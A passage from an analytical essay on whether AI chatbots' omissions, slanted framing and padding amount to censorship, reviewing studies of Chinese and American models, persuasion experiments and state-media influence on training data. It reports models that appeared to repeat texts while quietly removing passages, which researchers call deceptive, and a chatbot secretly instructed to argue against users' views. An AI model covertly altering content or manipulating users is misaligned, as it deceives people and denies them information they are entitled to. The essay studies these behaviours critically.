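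Suppose most of the 14 models say that a certain politician committed a war crime. Leaving the crime out counts as soft censorship only if at least 12 models mention it, since 80% of 14 is 11.2. If exactly 12 mention it, the other two models' omissions count. If one of those 12 then leaves it out, none of the three omissions counts, although the original two models' answers haven't changed.

Seven of the models were American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli. The table shows how the rule would treat some possible patterns of silence.

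| Models that leave out the crime | Models that mention it | Soft censorship? |
|---|---|---|
| Both Russian models | 12 of 14 (86%) | Yes, by both |
| All three Chinese models | 11 of 14 (79%) | No |
| Two Chinese models, while the third refuses to answer | 11 of 13 (85%) | Yes, by both |
| All nine American, French and Israeli models | 5 of 14 (36%) | No |

Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western panel may overstate omissions by other models. This could happen when a few Chinese or Russian models reflect the Western view of what matters and the rest don't. But the rule can also understate omissions. If all three Chinese models left out the same crime, the pattern that would most suggest a common cause, the rule would not count an omission. It also could never detect something that all the Western models leave out.

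Differences in length also complicate the comparison. Claude, YandexGPT and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan tended to have the highest omission rates and wrote the shortest answers. Claude's averaged about 1,010 tokens (the pieces into which models divide text), compared with 2,880 for DeepSeek's. A biography a third as long has to leave more out. Noels and colleagues didn't control for this, but a later study could ask every model for the same number of words. It could also check whether a model leaves out accusations more often than praise, since an answer that is merely short should omit some of both.

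The results for China are based on very few people. The models reached a consensus about a crime for only 9 of the 57 people born there, compared with 102 of the 408 born in other Asian countries. With only nine people, a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Consensus may also be rare because several models leave crimes out. If so, the consensus rule would find less soft censorship where there was more of it.

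The rule also doesn't account for how prominently an answer mentions something. A description could devote five paragraphs to a general's charity work and half a sentence to his war crimes and still pass. Because Noels and colleagues don't require intention, a model that has never learned about a crime gets the same mark as one whose developer trained it to omit the crime.

The study still gives a good reason to measure omissions as well as refusals. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high omission rate, so a researcher who counted only refusals could have mistaken it for an unusually open Chinese model. The rule is better for finding answers that deserve a closer look than for showing that any of them is censorship.

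### Comparing an answer with the model's reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the two in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, instead of comparing the model with a panel. They asked the model in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each as a social issue in China. The topics came from China Digital Times, which archives material that the Chinese authorities have suppressed. They also included 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

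Only 12 of the 646 topics produced no answer. Four triggered an error message and eight a blank reply. For another 72 topics, the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. These topics mostly concerned criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for people to act together. Counting only refusals would have found 12 suspicious topics instead of 84.

In these cases the model had evidently recognised the subject in its reasoning before changing it, so ignorance is a poor explanation. This is an advantage over the method of Noels and colleagues, which can't show whether a model that didn't mention the crime knew about it. However, an answer that drops every word of the topic is not a subtle omission. Noels and colleagues would call an entirely off-topic reply hard censorship, so much of what this test found may be closer to a refusal than to an omission.

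None of the 20 comparison topics produced an off-topic answer, but that is too few topics for this to mean much. Even if the model went off topic just as often on them, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing no off-topic answers. Matching words is also a rough way to tell whether an answer is on topic. It misses answers that discuss a protest without using its usual name, and it accepts answers that mention the name but say nothing about the protest.

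Qiu and colleagues looked for subtler changes by giving R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treating V3's answer as the one R1 should have given. R1's real answers were less likely than V3's to contain words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "government". They used words such as "innovation" and "enhance" more, which are among the most frequent in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The researchers conclude that DeepSeek suppresses critical language and replaces it with official language.

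This is weaker evidence than the off-topic answers. V3 received a passage of reasoning rather than a question, so it may sometimes have responded with feedback on the passage. The words that appeared in V3's versions but not in R1's include "suggestion", "improve", "objective" and "dimension", which people use when commenting on a draft. "Innovation" is also common in Chinese writing that has nothing to do with propaganda. A better comparison would give V3 the original question along with the reasoning and include many more uncensored topics.

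### Whether a slanted answer is censorship

Those who call such answers censorship can argue that someone who reads only that the mine employs 4,000 people knows as little about the arsenic as someone whose chatbot refused to answer, and has less reason to suspect that anything is missing. If Varenia's interior ministry had ordered the company to leave out the leak, most people would call the result censorship even though the chatbot had answered. Government censors have often cut passages from books and newspapers and allowed the rest to be published.

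A definition limited to refusals would also reward companies for hiding their restrictions. If refusing to repeat a passage can be censorship, quietly deleting it can be too. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that appeared to comply with a request to repeat a text but didn't. DeepSeek sometimes returned a blander summary, and GPT-5 sometimes removed the passages it treated as problematic. The researchers call this deceptive, and report that OpenAI developers have described this approach as the desired one for future models.

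The case against calling this censorship is that every answer has to select what to include and emphasise. Even a long biography of Stalin leaves out almost everything he did, and a writer who gives more space to the famines has to give less to the war. If leaving something out were enough for censorship, every encyclopedia would be censorship, as New Censorship Theory implies. Yadav and colleagues, who study refusals, run into this difficulty. They define censorship as a kind of refusal, but they also count omission and selective framing as censorship, though neither fits their definition and they measure neither.

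Critics of slanted answers also need an unslanted answer to compare them with, and every candidate can itself look slanted. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. On a five-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 on related political questions, and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57. Shu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a liberal bias, but the same numbers would show a conservative bias in Wikipedia if GPT-4o were the standard. The experiment shows that the two accounts affect readers differently, but not which of them is neutral.

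An answer written in a factual style can still be slanted by its framing. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) compared five Chinese and American chatbots and sorted their answers into categories. One example in the "factual" category reports China's economic output and the growth in household incomes while crediting the Communist Party with leading the country's economic transformation. Even if every figure is correct, the answer frames the growth as a party official might.

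Researchers also have to choose how to count refusals. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how closely models' answers followed the user's political identity. Most of the refusals by Google's Gemma went to users who were sceptical about climate change. Its score on climate questions was 0.20 when the researchers left refusals out and 0.69 when they scored each one as a centrist answer. A reader who saw only the higher number might think that Gemma was telling people what they wanted to hear, when it had mostly declined to answer some of them.

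These problems are serious for ranking chatbots by slant but less so for judging particular accusations, because many requests make clear what the answer should include. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat or translate an article, anything it leaves out is an omission. If she asks whether the mine has polluted the river, an answer that leaves out the arsenic has failed on any view of what matters. People can reasonably disagree about what belongs in a reply to "Tell me about President Oru", so an accusation based on such a broad request needs more support.

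If a chatbot mentions imprisoned rivals in its biography of every president except Oru, a critic can compare the biographies and object to the difference without saying what a perfectly neutral one would contain. Emphasis is hardest to judge without such a comparison, because the chatbot has withheld nothing and the dispute is only about proportion.

Even a clear omission meets only some of the conditions for censorship. The user has lost information, but someone must also have restricted it because they objected to its content. The missing leak could be censorship if the company removed it to please the Varenian government, or a poor answer if the chatbot omitted it for brevity.

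### Whether a follow-up question brings out the missing point

A direct follow-up question is one way to tell brevity from suppression. An omission is recoverable if the question brings out the missing point. Suppose the user reads that the mine employs 4,000 people and asks whether it has caused any pollution. If the chatbot then tells her about the arsenic and the three villages, it wasn't withholding the leak in any strong sense. If it refuses or changes the subject, brevity no longer explains the omission.

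Zhang's study wasn't designed for this test, but its questions allow a rough version. DeepSeek and Doubao introduced Xi Jinping in favourable terms. The Chinese chatbots then gave no answer when asked how his government had affected free speech, so users couldn't get the criticism that the introductions left out. ChatGPT also gave a favourable answer when Zhang asked how the Communist Party had improved living standards. But when Zhang asked why the party suppresses dissent, ChatGPT said this preserves the party's dominance. Its answer about living standards was one-sided because the question was, and a different question brought out the other side.

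The test depends on which follow-up the user asks. Many chatbots will mention the leak if asked "Did the mine leak arsenic last March?", but only someone who already knows about it would ask that. "Has the mine caused any problems?" is a fairer question because it doesn't assume that knowledge. Researchers could choose follow-ups based on what people really ask. In an experiment reported in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), about 81% of participants' opening questions about an unfamiliar topic simply asked what it was, and a common follow-up was to ask for its pros and cons. If a chatbot still leaves something out when asked for pros and cons, most users probably won't learn about it from the chatbot.

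A specific follow-up question has another weakness because a chatbot may agree with whatever the user suggests. To check for this, a tester could also ask about a leak that never happened. If the chatbot confirms both leaks, its answer doesn't show that it knew about the real one. A chatbot might also fail to confirm the real leak because it never learned about it. To check for that, the tester could ask in another language or, if the model displays its reasoning, look for mentions of the leak there.

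Emphasis framing needs a different test because the facts are already in the answer. The user could ask for the strongest criticism of the mine. If the chatbot supplies it as readily as it praised the mine, she can use it to correct the emphasis, but she has to think to ask.

A recoverable omission can still be censorship, just as having to return a card obstructed the reader in *Lamont v. Postmaster General*. If the Varenian government wanted to keep most people unaware of the leak, it might be satisfied with a chatbot that mentioned arsenic only when someone asked about pollution. Few people would ask, and the company could truthfully say that it had never hidden anything. Recoverability is therefore best treated as a measure of how much an omission obstructs the user. It can't show who was responsible or whether they objected to the missing fact.

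### Suppressing information by adding to it

Governments can also make information harder to find by surrounding it with other material. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts describes three methods of censorship in China. The authorities frighten people with punishment, create friction by making information slower or harder to reach, and flood the internet with material that competes with or distracts from what they want people to overlook. Roberts, Gary King and Jennifer Pan estimated in 2017 that the government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of them praise the country or change the subject instead of arguing with critics. Flooding makes people less likely to come across criticism, even if nothing is deleted.

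A chatbot can distract in a similar way. When Zhang asked for the differing views on the events of June 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing, DeepSeek praised the Communist Party's development goals and gave none of those views. That would be a serious omission even without the praise.

An answer that includes the relevant fact but buries it is harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot writes ten paragraphs on the mine's jobs, roads and schools, and mentions the arsenic in the ninth. Only a patient reader will find it. This resembles flooding because the extra material uses up the reader's attention. But flooding a feed with fake posts also buries what other people have written, whereas a padded answer buries only a sentence of its own. The user can also ask the chatbot for a shorter version, which a reader of social media can't do.

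Under Cohen and Cohen's definition, padding could be censorship if someone added it to stop users from noticing the leak, since the definition doesn't specify a method. A chatbot that is long-winded about every mine isn't censoring anyone, but if it gives brief answers about mines in other countries and ten paragraphs about Varenia's, the padding needs explaining.

### Whether subtle means mild

A slanted answer may be more harmful than a refusal, even though it gives the user some information, because it may change her mind. Several experiments have measured how much chatbots can change people's political opinions.

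Fisher and colleagues recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans and had them talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats reduced education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and reduced public safety's share by 6.6.

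The liberal and conservative versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but framed the choices differently. The conservative version spoke more about security, for example, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to emphasis framing. About 54% of the participants who talked to a biased version noticed the bias, and their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of participants who didn't. That comparison is less reliable than the main result, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice. The experiment was also small, used one old model and measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

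Shu and colleagues found smaller effects when people only read accurate summaries, without any conversation. Summaries that GPT-4o wrote from a liberal perspective moved readers 0.21 points in a liberal direction on the five-point scale, compared with Wikipedia. Conservative summaries moved them 0.11 points the other way, mainly because of readers who were already conservative.

Chatbots have larger effects when they openly try to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain and collected 76,977 responses (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025, later published in *Science*). They told the models to argue for a position, and the average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards it on a 100-point scale. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9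 points. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims. Most of the claims were accurate, although accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. A chatbot may therefore be able to change someone's mind without lying if it produces enough facts that favour one side.

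In an experiment published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found smaller effects on a more familiar choice, the 2024 US presidential election. Before the election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), the conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. This effect was larger than that of typical political advertising. The effect was much larger for a local vote on psychedelic drugs, where people probably had less settled opinions. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the experiment provides little evidence about slants that people don't expect.

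Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

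| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The change of one percentage point is too small to distinguish from no effect. One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants who had the secretly instructed version never encountered the subject. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even for people who did receive the arguments, the effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a whole conversation.

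These results are good evidence that a company would struggle to change opinions by slipping political remarks into conversations about other things. They are weaker evidence about slanted answers to political questions, because in those cases the user has already raised the subject. In a smaller test closer to that situation, within the same project, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So the effect of a slant seems to depend heavily on whether users ask about the subject.

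All of these experiments measured opinions or choices, and an omission can do harm without changing either. Someone who lives beside the river may dislike the mine just as much after reading an answer that leaves out the arsenic, but she may keep drinking the water. A small effect on political attitudes therefore does not show that leaving out a fact does little harm.

People also respond differently to subtle restrictions than to obvious ones. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied what happened when China abruptly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong. Because they noticed the block and wanted their photographs back, many users learned to get around it with virtual private networks, which disguise where a person is connecting from. The same software gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and other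 sites that China had blocked earlier, and some began to follow political news they hadn't been looking for.

A chatbot's refusal might similarly prompt the user to search elsewhere, which a silent omission wouldn't. But Instagram's users had a strong reason to look for a way around the block, because they had lost something they enjoyed every day. Someone whose chatbot won't answer one question about a mine may just move on. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites earlier research in which users found short, unexplained refusals particularly frustrating, but frustration could as easily make a person give up as keep looking.

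People seem to resist a slant better when they expect one. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a chatbot persuaded people less if they had first read that ChatGPT might be politically biased. In the eight-week experiment, users of even the restrained version rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A slant may be harder to notice when an answer only leaves something out, because the answer needn't contain any argument.

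None of these experiments compared a refusal with an omission or a slanted answer to the same question, so they can't establish which does more harm. In a simple direct comparison, researchers could ask people to find out how a mine has affected its neighbours, and give each person a full answer, a refusal, an answer that leaves out the arsenic leak or an answer that plays it down. They could let everyone search elsewhere, then test what people knew about the water and what they thought of the mine. If people who were refused went on to find the leak while those given the answer without it stopped looking, the omission would have done more harm. If both groups stopped looking, they would know equally little about the arsenic, but only the people who were refused would know that their question was still unanswered.

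## Whether censorship needs someone who intends it

Suppose a user asks about Varenia's state-owned mine, which has leaked arsenic, and the chatbot replies only that the mine employs 4,000 people. The leak could be missing from the answer for at least four reasons, and the user can't tell which from the answer alone.

| Route | What happened | Who meant to keep the leak from chatbot users? |
|---|---|---|
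| Order | The interior ministry told the company to leave it out | The ministry, and the company on its behalf |
| Anticipation | The company feared for its licence and left it out unasked | The company |
| Inheritance | The ministry cut it from newspapers, and the model learned from them | Nobody, though the ministry meant to keep it from newspaper readers |
| Side effect | The company rewarded its model for not alarming people about their health | Nobody |

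Cohen and Cohen require a censor who intentionally suppresses something, and Messina requires one who objects to the content. Uneven answers can meet both conditions if they result from orders or anticipation, but they meet neither if they are a side effect. Inheritance is harder to classify because someone did intend to hide the leak, but from other people, and perhaps years before anyone built the chatbot.

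One answer can also have several of these causes, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others. The Oversight Board thinks its results probably reflect a mixture of biases in training text, effects of post-training, and decisions by companies worried about liability and government influence.

### Orders

China has put its orders to AI companies in writing. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect that August and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with content that many other countries restrict, such as advocacy of terrorism. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security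 assessment and register their algorithms. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider refuses to comply, the authorities can suspend its service.

China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) turns this into engineering tasks. Companies must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". The recommended tests call for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which the company updates weekly, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Baidu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the standard.

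A company that follows these rules restricts its model on purpose, even if its staff would rather not. Similarly, a printer who pulps a book on a ministry's orders does so intentionally, though the threat of punishment may reduce his blame.

The existence of the rules doesn't prove that they cause the refusals. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) looked for signs of an effect by asking four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports, or Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. Seven of the models dated from 2023, and the other two, DeepSeek's and GPT-4o, from 2025.

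| Model, asked in Chinese | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 10% |
| The five American models | 0% to 2.8% |

The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. Some of their answers were false. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. But the two groups differ less clearly in inaccuracy than in refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, which is within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models.

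Censored training text is an alternative explanation for why Chinese models refuse more often than American ones, but Pan and Xu conclude that it can't explain the whole difference. Chinese companies train their models on Chinese text, from which censors have already removed a great deal. American models learn their Chinese partly from the same censored internet. If training text were the whole explanation, American models should refuse often when asked in Chinese, and Chinese models should refuse much less in English. Pan and Xu did find more refusals in Chinese, but the gap between the two languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

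This is a good argument if a model's answers in each language depend mainly on text in that language, but it is weaker if what a model learns in Chinese also affects its answers in English. A Chinese company might use a larger share of mainland text than an American one, and its model could then refuse in both languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, a study of how models judge political figures, notes that a model's region of origin affects its training data, languages and moderation rules together, which makes their effects hard to separate. But the form of the answers supports Pan and Xu. The Chinese models differ most from the American ones in their refusals, and a model that had learned little about a dissident would be more likely to write something vague or false than to apologise and decline.

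Pan and Xu also compared the models on 30 less sensitive questions and found a much smaller gap. This suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable or more cautious about everything. But the researchers confirmed that these topics were less sensitive by checking that information about them was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine. A model trained on censored text would still learn something about these topics, so we would also expect a smaller gap if the training text were the cause.

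ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four released before the 2023 measures took effect. That is consistent with the measures causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and it came out of academic research. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study can't establish that regulation caused the refusals. This matters more for them than for most researchers because they define censorship as restriction that a government mandates and companies are compelled to carry out. By that definition, the refusals they measured are what censorship would produce, but they still need evidence of compulsion to call any particular refusal censorship.

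### Anticipation

A company can censor without being ordered to if it can guess what the government would want blocked. China's measures prohibit "harming the nation's image" without explaining what harms it, so a cautious company may block anything that might be seen as harmful. Legal scholars call the result collateral censorship. A company that faces penalties for what it lets through but not for what it blocks has a reason to block too much.

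*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain why Chinese models refuse some criticism that wouldn't help anyone organise a protest. Chinese censors have often left such criticism on social media, partly because it shows the government what people are unhappy about. A company gains nothing from this information, but it could get into trouble if its chatbot wrote the criticism.

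Liu and colleagues tested ten models by sending each one the same requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. This is better evidence of a political restriction than a comparison between companies, because the model's training and general caution stay the same while the setting changes. The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. A company that only wanted to flatter the government would have little reason to refuse such requests, but the refusals fit research finding that Chinese censorship targets collective action more than criticism. The experiment can't show whether the companies followed an instruction or guessed at one, or whether the models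 picked up the pattern from training text, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

The 2025 standard may discourage excessive caution. It requires models to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit prohibited content. The recommended tests include at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, some about China's political system and history. If regulators enforce this requirement, a company could also get into trouble for refusing too much.

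Refusals can still go further than anyone intended. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. If that is the reason, someone meant to restrict discussion of Mao but not travel advice. The restriction would be censorship under Messina's definition, and refusing the travel advice would be a mistake in carrying it out.

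An American company that hoped to sell its chatbot in Thailand might also anticipate trouble and decide to avoid criticism of the king. This would meet the intention condition, because the company would be withholding the criticism deliberately to protect its business. On the state account, it would be censorship only if Thai officials had threatened the company. Palmer, who thinks outside powers cultivate most self-censorship, would ask how the company came to be afraid.

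It is hard to find out when a company has changed its chatbot's answers based on a guess about what a government wants. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests, but that would not reveal changes no government requested.

### Inheritance

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the most extensive evidence that state control of the media affects chatbots through their training text. It combines six studies, most of them about China.

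The researchers began with CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers can use for training. They looked for sequences of five words that also appeared in news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That was roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

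Commercial developers don't publish their training data, and they could have filtered out state media. To test whether commercial models had trained on it, researchers gave them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models supplied the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary web text. They had probably encountered these phrases in training, though not necessarily in a state newspaper. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that the same wording moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general information environment.

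They then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, additional training on it. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. In one example, the original model called China autocratic, and the retrained one called it democratic. State-scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, so the change didn't come merely from additional training in Chinese. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

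This experiment provides causal evidence that state media can make a model more favourable to a government, but it doesn't show how much state media has done so in ChatGPT or Claude. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution because models respond more to documents they have seen recently. A commercial model would have encountered the same articles among a vast amount of other text.

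Two audits looked for the expected pattern in commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine human annotators, who didn't know which answer was which, rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked. The audits show that the language of a question affects the answer, but they don't show why, because state control of the media is only one of many ways in which Chinese text differs from English text.

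The final study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a particular language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English, but there was little difference in countries with a freer press. This makes it less likely that the result for China is peculiar to the Chinese language, but it is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom may also have less independent writing online for other reasons, such as poverty, and a model may be less capable in their languages.

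Companies have since retired most of the commercial models the team audited in 2023 and 2024, so Solomon Messing, another of the researchers, reran the main tests on newer models, and the findings held. Across 38 countries, GPT-5.5's local-language answers tended to favour the government more where the press was less free, with a correlation of –0.89 (–1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. The newer models completed the phrases from state media much more often than the older ones had. DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured China in both languages, which fits Pan and Xu's view that language isn't the main reason Chinese models differ from American ones.

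These studies measured how favourable the answers were, not what they left out. The Llama experiment added state media to a model's training data without removing any criticism, so it tested something closer to the flooding that Roberts, who is also on the team, has described in China than to the deletion of a newspaper article. To test whether models inherit deletions, researchers could train one model on a censored source and another on an uncensored one. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) mentions two such sources that Yang and Roberts examined in 2021: Baidu Baike, a heavily censored Chinese encyclopedia, and Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks but doesn't edit.

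Models can also inherit restrictions in other ways. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes behaviour resembling censorship in DeepSeek-R1 that persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it, meaning those trained to imitate its answers. A developer who distils a model to save money could acquire these refusals without wanting them. A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up state media as it answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which assembled 118 million state media articles, found that such text makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Answers to questions asked in Uyghur may draw on few other sources.

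The developer does not have to intend anything in any of these cases. Good Authority adds that the researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but expect them to try now that the effect is known. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports the same concern. If Varenia's ministry began publishing articles about the mine so that models would learn from them, it would intend to influence chatbot users, even though the answers those users receive might not change.

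### Side effects

The evidence that uneven answers are unintended side effects of training is much weaker. Some refusals in the Oversight Board's study fit the idea that safety training taught models to avoid political criticism. Claude Opus 4, for example, declined to write a flyer about the Chinese government and gave as one reason that it could "potentially put individuals at risk", but a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it refused.

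The Board suggests that weak differences between countries may come from associations in training text, while more consistent behaviour is more likely to come from post-training. If so, a model that refuses the same flyer five times out of five probably learned to do so in post-training. But that doesn't show whether the developer wanted the refusal or was rewarding something else.

A developer could test this by training two copies of a model identically, except that one would receive extra rewards for protecting users from harm. The examples used for those rewards would never mention politics or particular countries. If only that copy refused to write the flyer about the Thai king, the refusal would be a side effect of the harm-protection training. Outside researchers could run the experiment on an open model, but only the companies could run it with their own post-training methods.

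If the refusal is a side effect, the company is in much the same position as the neighbour in Cohen and Cohen's example, whose lawnmower accidentally drowned out a conversation. The user in Brisbane still has no flyer, and she can complain that the company built a bad product or was careless, but not that anyone was trying to silence her.

### Every bias or every cut

The best reason to require intention is that "censorship" would otherwise cover nearly every bias. If a chatbot gives short answers about a small country's president because few people have written about him, nobody has suppressed anything. The remedy is to find more text, and accusing the company of censorship would lead people to look for a culprit who doesn't exist.

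Definitions built for measurement often leave out intent. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1, uses "local censorship" for cases where one model restricts its output on a topic and a set of comparison models don't. If the comparison models refuse too, it becomes "global censorship", which includes refusals to help people break into computer systems. This is a practical way to find unusual refusals. But a faulty medical filter that blocked questions about an inherited disease would count as local censorship if other companies' filters worked properly. And if every other model stopped criticising the Thai king, a refusal by R1 to criticise him would change from local to global censorship even though R1 hadn't changed.

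Noels and colleagues also dropped intention from their working definition, but they still ask who decides what counts as harmful and with what mandate. Qiu and colleagues want researchers to find out whether suppressed content is truly harmful or "strategically excluded to serve institutional interests". Strategic exclusion requires someone with a strategy, so researchers bring intention back in when they want to explain what they have counted.

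The best objection to requiring intention comes from translation. Suppose Varenia's ministry cuts the chapter about the arsenic leak from a history of the mine. A translator in Lisbon, who has never heard of the leak, faithfully translates the edition on sale into English. Her readers learn nothing about the leak because a censor removed the chapter. It would be strange to deny that they are reading a censored book just because the translator didn't know about the cut.

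It would be equally strange to call the translator a censor. The example shows that the person who delivers a censored text need not share the censor's intention. It doesn't show that censorship needs no intention, since the ministry intended the cut. Likewise, a chatbot's answer can be censored even though the company that supplied it isn't a censor. Inherited omissions could count as censorship, but a purely accidental side effect could not, because nobody at any stage wanted to suppress the information.

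The comparison is limited because anyone can find the translator's missing chapter by comparing editions, while a model blends a huge number of texts. Foreign newspapers may have reported the leak, and if the model omits it anyway, the ministry's cuts may not be the reason. Rulers and churches have also destroyed books for thousands of years, and every historian works with what survived. If any trace of an old suppression makes an answer censored, the term again applies to almost everything. It would be sensible to count an inherited omission as censorship only when there is good evidence that the answer would have included the missing fact if the censor had left the sources alone.

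### Censorship by proxy

The Oversight Board's idea of censorship by proxy is a similar middle position. The Board writes that the "opaque extension of illegitimate speech restrictions" could qualify, "whether intentional or not". The company need not intend anything, but it must extend a state's restriction to people whom that state's law doesn't bind. Board co-chair Paolo Carozza told Engadget in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that technologies can affect people's ability to express themselves in ways that aren't "necessarily intentional or direct".

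The idea fits Chinese models that people use abroad. China's measures apply only to services for the mainland public, so they don't require a chatbot to refuse anything to a user in Lisbon. But Liu and colleagues explain that a restriction trained into a model is present in every copy, whereas a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service. A Portuguese firm that builds on an open Chinese model could therefore enforce a Chinese restriction on Portuguese customers without knowing it. The restriction would still be deliberate and come from a censor, even though the firm and its customers are outside that censor's jurisdiction.

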